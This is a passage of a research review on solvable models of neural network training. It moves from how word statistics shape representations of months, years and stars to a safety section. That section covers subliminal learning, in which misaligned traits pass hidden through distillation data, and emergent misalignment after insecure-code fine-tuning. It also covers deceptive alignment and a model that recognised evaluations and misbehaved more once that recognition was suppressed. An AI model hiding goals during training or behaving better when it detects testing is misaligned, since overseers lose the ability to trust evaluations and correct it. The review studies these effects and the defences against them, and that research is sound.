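This formula treats the year as continuous. For twelve discrete months, the ratios are 1 : 0.58 : 0.42, and the circle accounts for a little over half of the variance. Plotting a third dimension adds a wave that rises and falls twice a year, which bends the circle into a saddle shape. Other researchers had seen this shape in language models before there was a theory of it.

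### How closely the models matched

Karkada and colleagues estimated the width from word counts and compared the predicted shapes with word embeddings that they computed from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. They also compared the shapes with representations from Gemma 2 2B, which they gave prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The predicted circle of months and the predicted curve for the years from 1700 to 2020 resembled both kinds of representation. For American states, they also tested EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns whole passages into vectors.

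The researchers judged the agreement to be excellent, but showed it in plots and gave no score. The theory gets the relative sizes of the waves right, but usually not the absolute size of the shapes. Gemma's representations also contained patterns unrelated to time or place. The model processes numbers digit by digit, so 1735 and 1835 had similar representations. Its strongest component for the states mostly marked two-token names, such as "New York", and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

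In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) compared the predicted and actual positions of the months, though only in word embeddings. Using 17 million words of Wikipedia, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the names of the months.

The same shape appears in a model that learns only from word pairs, which suggests that a language model needs no special understanding of the calendar to produce it. These results do not prove that the statistics of word pairs cause the circle in Gemma, because nobody solved Gemma's training equations. Prieto and colleagues had given the same explanation for the circle in their superposition model.

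### Reading a year with a linear probe

Years do not wrap around, so the waves must fit a range with two ends. For a width of 0.5, the slowest wave completes about three quarters of a cycle between the earliest and latest years. The years therefore form an open, curved line, and the faster waves add the ripples that researchers had seen in language models. Karkada and colleagues plotted pairs of components from their Wikipedia embeddings against each other and found the looping curves that the theory predicts. The curves had kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that the statistics no longer depend only on the interval between years.

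Earlier work had shown that linear probes can read dates and map coordinates from language models. This is less surprising once we know that the representation consists of waves, because adding up waves of increasing frequency can approximate a straight line. Suppose a probe uses the r strongest components of a concept that varies along one dimension. If the waves wrap around, as they do for months, the part of the variance that the best probe misses is about

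12/(π²r)

The error is about 11% with ten components and about 1% with a hundred. Halving it takes twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map, because a map has two dimensions.

To test this, Karkada and colleagues trained probes on 60 of the years between 1900 and 2020 and tested them on 60 others. The error on the training years fell as predicted. The error on the other years rose sharply when the number of components reached 60, because the probe could then fit its training data perfectly, including the noise. A penalty on large probe weights removed this peak.

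A successful probe is therefore weaker evidence than it might appear. If a linear probe can read the year from a language model's activations, the model may have computed something about history, or it may only have learned which years people mention together.

### The circle without any pairs of months

Karkada and colleagues also tested whether the circle depends on months occurring together in the text. In the table of co-occurrences, they set every entry for a pair of months to the value expected by chance. They describe this as removing all the sentences in which two months occur together, although they edited the table, not the text. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order.

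The missing information comes from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" shows the opposite pattern. A table of the twelve months and just ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the months' order, but a table with the number words "one" to "seventeen" in place of the seasonal words was not.

The theory explains this with a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects many words at once. The eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing the 144 entries for the months, out of 625 million in the table, hardly affects them. The circle survives only because the embedding has fewer dimensions than words and so keeps only the patterns that many words share. With as many dimensions as words, it would reproduce the edited entries exactly and lose the circle.

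If the same holds for language models, removing passages that directly connect certain concepts may not stop a model from learning how those concepts are related. That would matter to developers who filter training data for safety, but the experiment used word embeddings and harmless concepts.

### Chords and stars

Moving every month forward by one is an example of a symmetry. In mathematics, a group is a collection of reversible changes that can be combined, such as the rotations of a sphere. In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the theory to groups of symmetries. If the changes in a group don't alter the co-occurrence statistics of a family of words, the words' embeddings must be made of a fixed set of patterns that depend on the group, called its irreducible representations. The text determines only how strong each pattern is. For the months, these patterns are the waves.

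One test of the theory used music, treating chords as words. The 24 major and minor chords have two kinds of symmetry: moving every note up or down by the same amount, and turning the intervals upside down. In 371 Bach chorales, these symmetries accounted for 82% of the variation in how often chords occur near each other. Given these symmetries, the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. The embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and the chords appeared in the order called the circle of fifths. A small transformer trained on chord sequences showed the same structure, with a similarity of 0.91. The transformer test is less demanding because its prediction was based on the transformer's own activations rather than on chord counts.

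Berdnikov and Liokumovich reported in 2026 that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere, and wondered whether word statistics could explain it. In the theory, if co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the patterns are spherical harmonics, which are waves on a sphere. The simplest three are a point's x, y and z coordinates, which give the sphere itself. The theory also predicts components in groups of five and seven that nobody had reported.

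Storan and colleagues found groups of components in this order in five of the seven models in the earlier study. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, the similarity to the predicted patterns was 0.92 for the sphere and 0.73 for the next group. Randomly reassigning the objects gave 0.12 and 0.17. The prediction was made before the observation, although the activations had already been published.

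It is less clear that word counts produced the sphere. Spherical harmonics follow whenever the similarity between two objects' activations depends only on the angle between the objects, whatever the reason. A model could also learn where stars are from passages that state their positions. For independent evidence, the researchers built embeddings from four public-domain stargazing guides and found a similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 by chance. But they had chosen these four from 24 astronomy books because their word statistics already correlated with positions in the sky. The 17 million words of Wikipedia showed no such correlation. Simulations suggested that guides with 32 to 64 times as much text would match the language model.

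### Where pair counts stop

A word embedding model gives each word a single vector, whatever its context. In Wikipedia embeddings, the months form a circle, but "May" is out of place because it is also a verb. In Gemma, "May" is also out of place through all the layers when the prompt is just that word. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the distortion fades from layer to layer. The theory does not explain this, which Karkada and colleagues name as a limitation. Symmetric pair counts also ignore word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contribute the same counts.

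Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how much of a language model's behaviour average attention captures. For each attention head, they averaged the attention from one type of token to another over a large body of text. They then replaced the real attention with these averages and predicted how the average representation of each common token changes from layer to layer. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between the predicted and true values was above 0.9 through the middle layers and above 0.75 in the last layer.

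Replacing the attention averages with co-occurrence counts made the predictions worse, but less so than the other substitutes tested. Co-occurrence counts are therefore a good but incomplete approximation of what attention does on average. Because the attention averages come from the trained model, they cannot predict its geometry from text alone, the way M* does for word embeddings.

Adler and colleagues also made the replacement at different stages of training in three Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion weights. Early in training, it had almost no effect on the loss. The effect grew once the models began to depend on the particular context, around the time induction heads form. A theory based on averages over pairs may therefore describe a language model quite well early in training but miss much of what the fully trained model does with a prompt.

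The small networks used rotation to add numbers on a clock, but a language model that represents the months as a circle doesn't necessarily use rotation to find the month five months after November. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, which found that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. Pair counts don't show which method a model will learn, or how it combines several facts to answer a question.

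Researchers are still working out which other structures pair counts can explain. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), Nava and Wyart extend the approach to nouns that form a hierarchy, a case Korchinski and colleagues had left open. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) studies a semantic geometry that appears temporarily during next-token training on artificial data that has no co-occurrence statistics to explain it. Pair counts may therefore be sufficient to produce some of these geometries, but not the only possible cause.

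### Designing probes and dictionaries

The theory gives people who build probes a baseline that takes little compute. They can factorize M* for a similar text and train the same probe on the resulting word vectors. If the probe does as well on these vectors as on the language model, its result does not require a language model. The theory also indicates how many components to include. The circle of months is enough to place a month roughly in the year, but finer distinctions are in faster waves with less variance, which a probe restricted to the top few components would miss.

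A dictionary of single directions fits these shapes poorly, since a sparse autoencoder tends to split the circle of months into twelve separate latents. The symmetry of a concept suggests better units. For months, these are planes, one for each frequency, and for stars, they are blocks of three, five and seven dimensions. Researchers could build these units into the dictionary or use them afterwards to group related latents. Neither Karkada and colleagues nor Storan and colleagues built such a dictionary, so it is unknown whether it would work better than an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

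The theory also requires someone to name the family of words and guess its symmetry first, and Storan and colleagues expect many families to have no symmetry. It is therefore more useful for checking a known concept than for discovering an unexpected one. The gap between an attention head's actual output and its average may be more helpful for finding behaviour that depends on context. Adler and colleagues ranked heads by this gap and used the top ones to build function vectors, the compact task encodings described earlier. These vectors transferred a task to new prompts about as accurately as vectors from heads chosen by the usual method of intervening on the model, and ranking the heads took only one forward pass.

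## Safety failures explained with solvable models, 2025 and 2026

Solvable models would be more useful for safety if they explained how training makes a model misbehave, not just harmless test cases like months and stars. They have come closest to doing this for subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

### A preference passed on through numbers

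Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They gave a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) telling it to love owls. They then asked it to continue lists of numbers and discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers. They fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student did not receive the system prompt but often named the owl as its favourite animal.

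In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cats, using a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The original model chose the cat in 3.1% of answers. A student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher chose it in 2.9%, and a student trained on numbers from a teacher biased toward cats chose it in 91.1%.

Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way. Developers often train models on other models' outputs, a practice called distillation, and may find nothing to remove when they filter those outputs for harmful text. However, transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the signal depends on the weights they share.

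### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains this dependence. Let θ₀ be the weights from which both models start, and let J be the matrix of gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights, calculated at θ₀ for some input. If the teacher's weights change by a small amount Δ_T, its outputs change by about JΔ_T. The student now takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With step size η, its weights change by

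Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

To compare the directions of the two changes, we take their dot product:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves in a direction opposed to the teacher's, whatever inputs it trains on. If the teacher acquired its trait by taking a small gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged to first order. The student learns nothing about the trait only if the teacher's change has no effect on the teacher's outputs for the training inputs. The argument uses the same linearization as the neural tangent kernel, but the network need not be wide because the steps are small.

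We can check this in a network with one input, fixed at 1, and one linear hidden unit. A weight w connects the input to the hidden unit. Weights a and c connect the hidden unit to the output we care about, aw, and an extra output, cw. Both models start with w = 1, a = 1 and c = 2, so their outputs are 1 and 2.

The teacher trains only on the first output, which moves w and a to 1.1. This raises its first output to 1.21 and, as a side effect, its extra output to 2.2. The student trains only on the extra output. With η = 0.2, the formula gives w = 1.08 and c = 2.04, so the student's extra output is about 2.2, like the teacher's. Its first output also rises, from 1 to 1.08, although it never trained on that output.

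A student that starts with a = −1 has the same extra output, so it makes the same changes to w and c, but its first output moves in the wrong direction, from −1 to −1.08. The theorem requires shared starting weights because the same training can have opposite effects on networks that start with different weights.

### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Besides its ten outputs for the digits, the network had a few extra outputs, which the teacher's training ignored. The student learned to match only these extra outputs, on images of random noise. It saw no digits and no labels, but could then classify digits far better than chance. Li and colleagues varied the conditions:

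| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Same starting weights, training only the hidden layer | 73.1% |
| Same starting weights, training only the extra outputs' weights | 8.4% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The trait therefore passes through the layer that both sets of outputs share, as in the small example. Accuracy also rose sharply as the number of extra outputs increased from one to ten. Li and colleagues derived from the linearized equations that each extra output transmits at most one direction of the hidden representation.

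The theorem covers only one small step, whereas real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed 100 students through training and compared each step with the direction that would have improved digit classification. The two were positively aligned on 78% of steps, but very weakly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component from the aligned steps, average accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, although the students matched the extra outputs as well as before. Some of the fall may have come from the components that worked against classification, which the intervention left in place. Even so, the result is good evidence that many small steps of the kind the theorem describes produce the effect.

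They also tested a proposed defence called liminal training, which penalises the student early in training for departing from its original outputs. This slowed the transfer, but accuracy still reached 49%.

### A solvable version for language models

The theorem doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, in which the teacher differs from the student only by a system prompt. Their weights are the same, so Δ_T is zero. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, proposed that the prompt acts like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's activations. They estimated it from the average difference between the activations with and without the prompt. Removing this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. Fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, and undoing the shift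 removed more than half of the acquired preference.

This account can predict which traits will transfer before anyone trains a student. Across 16 animals, students mostly acquired the preferences that a steering vector could produce in the original Qwen model, with a correlation of 0.75. Steering could not make the model prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn these preferences either. The account also fits the failure of traits to transfer between different base models, because a vector's side effects on numbers differ from model to model. Steering the OLMo model towards a trait made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

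Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, solved a version of this problem. They froze the language model's weights, gave the teacher a known steering vector v, and let the student learn only a vector of its own. The student's first step is proportional to Fv, where F is the average of JᵀΛJ over the training text. J is now the gradient of the model's scores with respect to the vector, and Λ accounts for the conversion of scores into probabilities. After k steps, the student has recovered a fraction

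1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

of the part of v that lies along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ. It therefore first learns the directions that most affect the numbers, much as a kernel model learns some patterns faster than others. Chen and colleagues trained a student on 500 sequences from a Qwen teacher for 10,000 steps. The vector it learned had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the predicted one.

That student was trained on the teacher's full probabilities for every token. Students are usually trained only on the tokens the teacher sampled, which adds random noise. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the noise from N tokens is typically √(λ/N). Training in effect divides this noise by λ to recover v, which leaves an error of 1/√(λN). A direction with a hundredth of the eigenvalue needs a hundred times as many tokens for the same accuracy.

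This explains why most demonstrations need tens of thousands of examples. It also implies that new answers to old prompts should help as much as new prompts, because both average out the noise. Chen and colleagues confirmed this. Few solvable models have made such specific predictions about large language models, though this one covers a student that learns a single vector, not one that adjusts its weights. Developers who distil from full probabilities may transfer traits with much less data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise treats full probabilities as a richer channel for passing on misaligned behaviour.

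### Is it an artifact of how people fine-tune?

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a model's weight matrices and adds a trainable correction to each. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can use. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Transfer also depended on context, as one student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in its training and 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning or when they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent. These restrictions don't apply to the small digit networks.

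*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim about LoRA. Lower ranks need larger learning rates, and when Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank increased. With 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But penalties on large weight changes also strengthened transfer at high ranks, so low rank is not essential. With far more distinct examples, full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent also produced transfer. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) had already tested both methods with a steered teacher in *Subliminal Steering* and, according to Feng and colleagues, found transfer with both.

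Calling the effect an artifact therefore seems too strong, although it is sensitive to context. The theorem predicts none of these differences. It gives the sign of the first step's effect, but not whether the student will learn the trait rather than fit the numbers in some other way. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting the student favours simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is one of them. If so, a developer who restricts fine-tuning to avoid side effects may make trait transfer worse.

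Traits can also transfer between different base models. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer of this kind, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports that it is much weaker than transfer within one model. The theorem doesn't guarantee transfer between models with different starting weights, but it doesn't rule it out. Work described in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) suggests that ordinary text carries traits between models more easily than numbers do. This may be partly because the text still contains faint hints of the trait after filtering, so a different model could learn the trait from the text's meaning.

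### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, used the theorem to motivate a defence. Most defences require someone to know which trait to look for. Egan and colleagues instead fine-tune the same base model on several datasets from one teacher and compare the resulting weight changes. They assume that the trait contributes about equally to every change, while the skills each dataset teaches vary. Their estimate of the trait's direction is

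S⁻¹ × (average weight change)

where S is the covariance of the changes across datasets.

Suppose three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 along the trait's direction, and by 1, 3 and 5 along the direction of some skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 3 for the skill, so it points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.02 and 2.67, and the two directions are uncorrelated. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 1.1 for the skill, so the resulting estimate points almost entirely towards the trait. Investigators can exaggerate this direction in the model, read the model's output, and remove the direction if they find something unwanted.

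Egan and colleagues tested the method on seven new tasks with a Qwen model. The method recovered the animal preferences without labels and suppressed them with almost no loss of task performance.

The theorem gives a reason to expect every dataset to push the student somewhat towards the teacher, but it does not imply that the pushes are equal. JᵀJ depends on the data, so one dataset may transmit much more of the trait than another. The method therefore also has to assume that datasets transmit the trait fairly evenly, which Egan and colleagues defend by arguing that an unevenly transmitted trait is less dangerous. The method also returns a direction even when there is no trait, so someone still has to interpret the result.

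### Adversarial examples and crowded representations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network misreads it. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition contributes to this weakness. In their toy model, the output for feature i receives an unwanted xⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) from every other feature j. These contributions normally have mixed signs and largely cancel. But an attacker who can raise or lower every feature by a small amount ε can choose the signs so that they all add up, which shifts the output, before the ReLU, by about

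ε Σⱼ |Wᵢ·Wⱼ|

With 10,000 features in random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the overlaps between feature i and the others average about 0.025 in size and add up to about 250. Changing every feature by 0.004 can therefore shift the output for feature i by about 1, as if that feature were fully present. In a network with a separate dimension for each feature, the same attack would shift the output by only 0.004.

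Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became easier to attack as they stored more features per dimension. In 2025, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* showed that the arrangement of the features predicts which changes an attacker will make to an input. Correlated data make that arrangement more reproducible, so this result would help explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. The paper reported related results for an image classifier trained on small photographs.

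Gorton and Lewis, also in 2025, used toy models to test whether superposition and robustness affect each other. Changing the amount of superposition changed how robust a network was to adversarial attacks, and adversarial training changed its superposition. In ResNet-18, they tested only the effect of adversarial training. That result is weaker evidence of a causal link between superposition and robustness, because adversarial training might affect each separately.

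Small effects can also add up without superposition. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a linear classifier has the same weakness because it sums over thousands of pixels. Real attackers also may not be able to change every feature independently, since they control pixels rather than features. The superposition account explains a long-known problem and makes new predictions about the direction of attacks, but superposition has not been shown to be the main cause in large networks.

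### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Experts surveyed before publication had failed to predict it.

Later work has linked the effect to directions in activation space. Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn to limit its misbehaviour to the narrow domain if training also penalises departures from the original model's outputs. Without the penalty, it learns to misbehave more generally, which they found to be the more efficient and stable solution.

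A linear model with two adjustable weights illustrates what "efficient" means. One weight, g, acts on a signal for general bad behaviour, which is present in every conversation with strength 2. The other, n, acts on a signal present only in coding tasks, with strength 1. Fine-tuning on insecure code requires the model's output on coding tasks, 2g + n, to equal 1. Gradient descent from zero reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, g = 0.4 and n = 0.2. In other conversations, the output is 2g = 0.8, so most of the bad behaviour spreads. Confining it to code requires g = 0 and n = 1, which makes the sum of squared weights five times as large.

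But if we swap the strengths of the two signals, only a fifth of the behaviour spreads. Researchers therefore can't use the model to predict anything without measuring the corresponding strengths in a language model before fine-tuning it. Linearization has the same limitation, because researchers have to compute the kernel between a coding task and an ordinary question from the actual language model. These calculations help explain emergent misalignment in hindsight, but they did not predict it.

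The example also suggests why penalties can have opposite effects, since penalising large weights favours the general solution while penalising changed answers in other conversations favours the narrow one. Feng and colleagues found that several kinds of penalty strengthened subliminal learning, so a defence against one kind of unwanted generalisation may encourage another.

### Deception by a capable agent

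Solvable models are much further from explaining deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to protect goals its developers don't share. Simon and colleagues want a theory of training to provide rigorous foundations for safety work. Such a theory would need to describe a system that can recognise that it is being trained and choose answers based on their later consequences in order to derive when deceptive alignment arises.

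The linear networks, kernels and superposition models only turn an input into an output and cannot affect the data they learn from. An agent trained by trial and error influences what it sees next, and a deceptive one would also influence what its developers believe about it. The subliminal learning theorem applies to deceptive teachers too, so a deceptive tendency might spread to a student with the same starting weights. But the theorem assumes the teacher already has the trait and does not explain how a model would become deceptive.

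## The dispute over whether simple models are representative, 2023 to 2026

By 2023, researchers had reverse-engineered a network that does modular addition and mapped the polygons that features form in the superposition model. Neither result had fixed a problem in a deployed system, and some people in AI safety began to argue that the field was studying the wrong networks.

### Complaints about toy problems in 2023

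The critics objected to how researchers chose their tasks. Papers seldom explained why they studied modular addition or curve detection, so readers could not tell how many other tasks the researchers had tried and dropped. These tasks also have solutions that a person can write down in advance, which makes it easy to think of a good hypothesis about how a network solves them. Engineers use neural networks for tasks where nobody can write down a solution, such as recognising pedestrians, and thinking of a good hypothesis is the hardest part of explaining those networks.

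The clock algorithm is a partial exception to this description. A rule for addition modulo 113 is easy to write down, but the network used cosines and sines, and Nanda, Chan and colleagues had to discover that from its weights. The critics' complaint about labour is harder to answer, because experts worked out these circuits by hand and a language model is far too large to analyse that way.

The critics wanted some exploratory work on toy models, but thought it took up too much of the field's effort. They called for benchmarks that compare interpretability tools with other methods. Defenders replied that solving toy problems has often led to theories that later solved real ones, and that nobody can predict which small results will prove useful. The critics answered that six years of work on circuits should have produced some competitive tools. History also supports the defenders less than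 it seems to, because people forget the toy problems that, unlike the Ising model, led nowhere.

A milder warning from within the field concerned detailed research plans about toy models that never include a check of whether real language models work the same way. Some work on small models does include this check. Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads in full-scale models, and the researchers who found hedging in a toy autoencoder later measured it in Gemma 2. The theory of the order in which networks learn frequencies has not been checked in real language models.

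A 2023 essay on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread defended small circuits as a way to establish facts. If an image classifier has a dog-head detector in one layer and detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer before, those earlier features together reliably predict a dog's head. A linear probe will therefore appear to find a dog-head detector one layer too early, while tracing the circuit shows which layer really has it. This is a good reason to study small parts of a network, but the network need not be a toy model. Sceptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate among safety researchers, objected that even with dictionary learning, such work explained little of a real model's performance.

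### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

*Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (Tan, 2024) gives one researcher's reasons for leaving mechanistic interpretability. Tan wanted to know what a model's goals and beliefs are, and cared about modular addition only if the insights carried over to such questions. A search for the circuits behind refusals in a small Gemma model had found little. Tan also argued that the systems researchers need to understand were changing, because companies now deploy models together with tools, scaffolding and other models, while circuit research studies a single transformer. Tan hoped that safety researchers could make progress without an underlying theory, as doctors did when they practised inoculation long before germ theory.

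Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, extended the criticism from toy models to all attempts to explain networks by their parts. They note that meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere and that few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and the two doubt that anyone could condense its behaviour into a paragraph without losing the rare cases. Those cases are often the dangerous ones, and an explanation that holds for 99.9% of requests still fails for 1,000 in every million.

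Hendrycks and Hiscott also listed methods that had caused excitement and then disappointed. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those neurons did worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved too. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can use to detect and change traits such as honesty. But this approach often treats a concept as a direction in activation space, so it needs a theory of when concepts are directions as much as circuit research does.

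Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answered arguments of this kind. He argued that neural networks should be easier to understand than organisms because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists have not given up on understanding organisms. He also credited the discovery of induction heads with improvements to state-space models, which process text through a running summary instead of full attention. Researchers first found induction heads in two-layer transformers, so this is a practical benefit from a toy model. But Potts had no comparable success in safety to report. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and its developers corrected it by changing the training and the system prompt, without using interpretability as far as is publicly known.

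In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety, as Nanda (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team planned to measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal. One such task is to extract a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

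The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become better at recognising tests. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on tests had dropped to 0%, but rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The DeepMind team warns that it is hard to verify that such a change comes from removing the recognition and not from a side effect of the intervention. Still, the result is closer to the kind of success that Potts found missing, and it required very little theory.

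The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders without knowing what a better score was good for. It now advises researchers to try the simplest method first and to limit open-ended exploration, ideally to about two weeks, before looking for a proxy task that tests the resulting idea. Solvable models can meet this standard, because a falsifiable prediction about a real model counts as a proxy task. The account of subliminal learning that predicted which animal preferences a student model would acquire is an example. A proof about artificial sequences meets the standard only once someone tests it on a language model.

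In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defended the goal of fully understanding networks, pointing to increasingly simple circuits that pass strict tests, including those from his group's work on circuit sparsity. Newton is a weak precedent for any particular theory, since most ambitious theories fail. But the comment identifies a drawback of the pragmatic approach, which will tend to reject ideas whose first use is hard to foresee.

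*The Story So Far*, an account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that by 2024 and 2025, strategies that had worked on artificially simple systems had failed on real language models. This claim is too broad, because induction heads perform the same function in large models as in toy ones.

### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a scientific theory of deep learning is already emerging and proposed calling it learning mechanics. The name compares training, in which gradients move a network's weights, to mechanics, in which forces move objects. The theory would predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss, rather than the value of every weight. They find evidence for it in solvable models, in limits such as infinite width, in simple empirical laws, in theories of training settings such as muP, and in patterns that recur across different networks.

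Proponents argue that researchers can learn from solvable models what to look for in realistic networks. A complete theory must also cover the simple cases, so the solved models can serve as checks on it. For example, a general theory that predicts the wrong learning curve for a deep linear network must be false.

For interpretability, they offer to turn its four working assumptions into statements with conditions attached. The models described so far give an idea of what this would involve:

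- **Linearity.** Independent yes-or-no attributes produce single directions in word embeddings, while the months produce a circle. The statistics of the text determine which of the two to expect.
- **Locality.** Training leaves the hidden representation of a linear network free to rotate, so nothing singles out individual units. A ReLU acts on each unit separately and removes most of this freedom.
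- **Sparsity.** The superposition model gives an exact limit on how often two features can be active before sharing a dimension stops paying off.
- **Compositionality.** This has the least support from solved models, most of which have too few layers to build complex computations out of simpler ones.

Simon and colleagues expect interpretability researchers to supply phenomena in return. Induction heads and the clock algorithm have already prompted several mathematical theories.

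Critics say that decades of work should have produced a theory by now. Proponents reply that the systems worth explaining are recent, that experiments are cheap and that most sciences took decades to mature. They agree that a theory of large language models is far off, but think that theories of separate parts are useful in the meantime, citing muP and data attribution as examples.

Sceptics thought the paper argued more convincingly that a theory will emerge than that it will be useful. Apart from muP, they saw mostly explanations of things people already knew. They also pointed out that learning mechanics does not aim to explain the algorithm inside any particular network, so nobody could use it to audit one. They considered the superposition model more productive than all the formal theory, because at least one leading AI company uses descendants of the sparse autoencoder in production.

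This comparison counts against elaborate mathematics but not against simple models. It also gives the superposition model a lot of credit for a technique with older roots. The point about auditing is more serious, because Simon and colleagues accept it. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology. They expect their theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. The theory's value for safety therefore depends on whether interpretability researchers can build on it.

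### Missing nonlinearity

Real networks are nonlinear in both their weights and their inputs, whereas deep linear networks are nonlinear only in their weights and kernel models only in their inputs. Analyzing models that are nonlinear in both is the first open problem that Simon and colleagues list. Theorists have solved several special cases, including one family in which the correct output depends on a single direction in the input, f(x) = g(w · x), where g is a curve. Suppose x has 1,000 entries and g is a cubic. A kernel that treats all directions alike has to estimate all of the roughly 167 million possible cubic terms, while a network that finds w needs to learn only 1,000 numbers and a curve. Theorists have proved that nonlinear networks can learn such functions from fewer examples than kernels need. But the proofs assume random inputs with a bell-shaped distribution, and no general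 framework connects this case to the others.

Theory has had more success with the path training takes. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½sx², where s is the curvature. A gradient step of size η changes x to (1 − ηs)x, so if s is greater than 2/η, x flips sign at every step and grows. The curvature s also depends on the other weights, and the swings in x add a term ½x²∇s to their gradient. This pushes those weights towards lower curvature until the swings die down. Simon and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Cohen and colleagues, who found that gradient flow with a curvature penalty closely models the whole training path of realistic networks. The method works for several training algorithms, provided every step uses the full dataset. This is evidence against the claim that theory cannot handle nonlinear networks at all. But the calculation starts from the network's actual loss function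 and does not predict which features the network will learn.

A good test would use features that linear models cannot learn, such as the odd-or-even rule. A nonlinear theory would have to predict, before training, how many examples a standard transformer needs to learn this rule alongside easier ones, and how that number changes with width and depth. The objection that simple models are unrepresentative would be much weaker if such predictions held across several architectures, but it would be right if every architecture needed its own theory.

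### Missing structure of natural data

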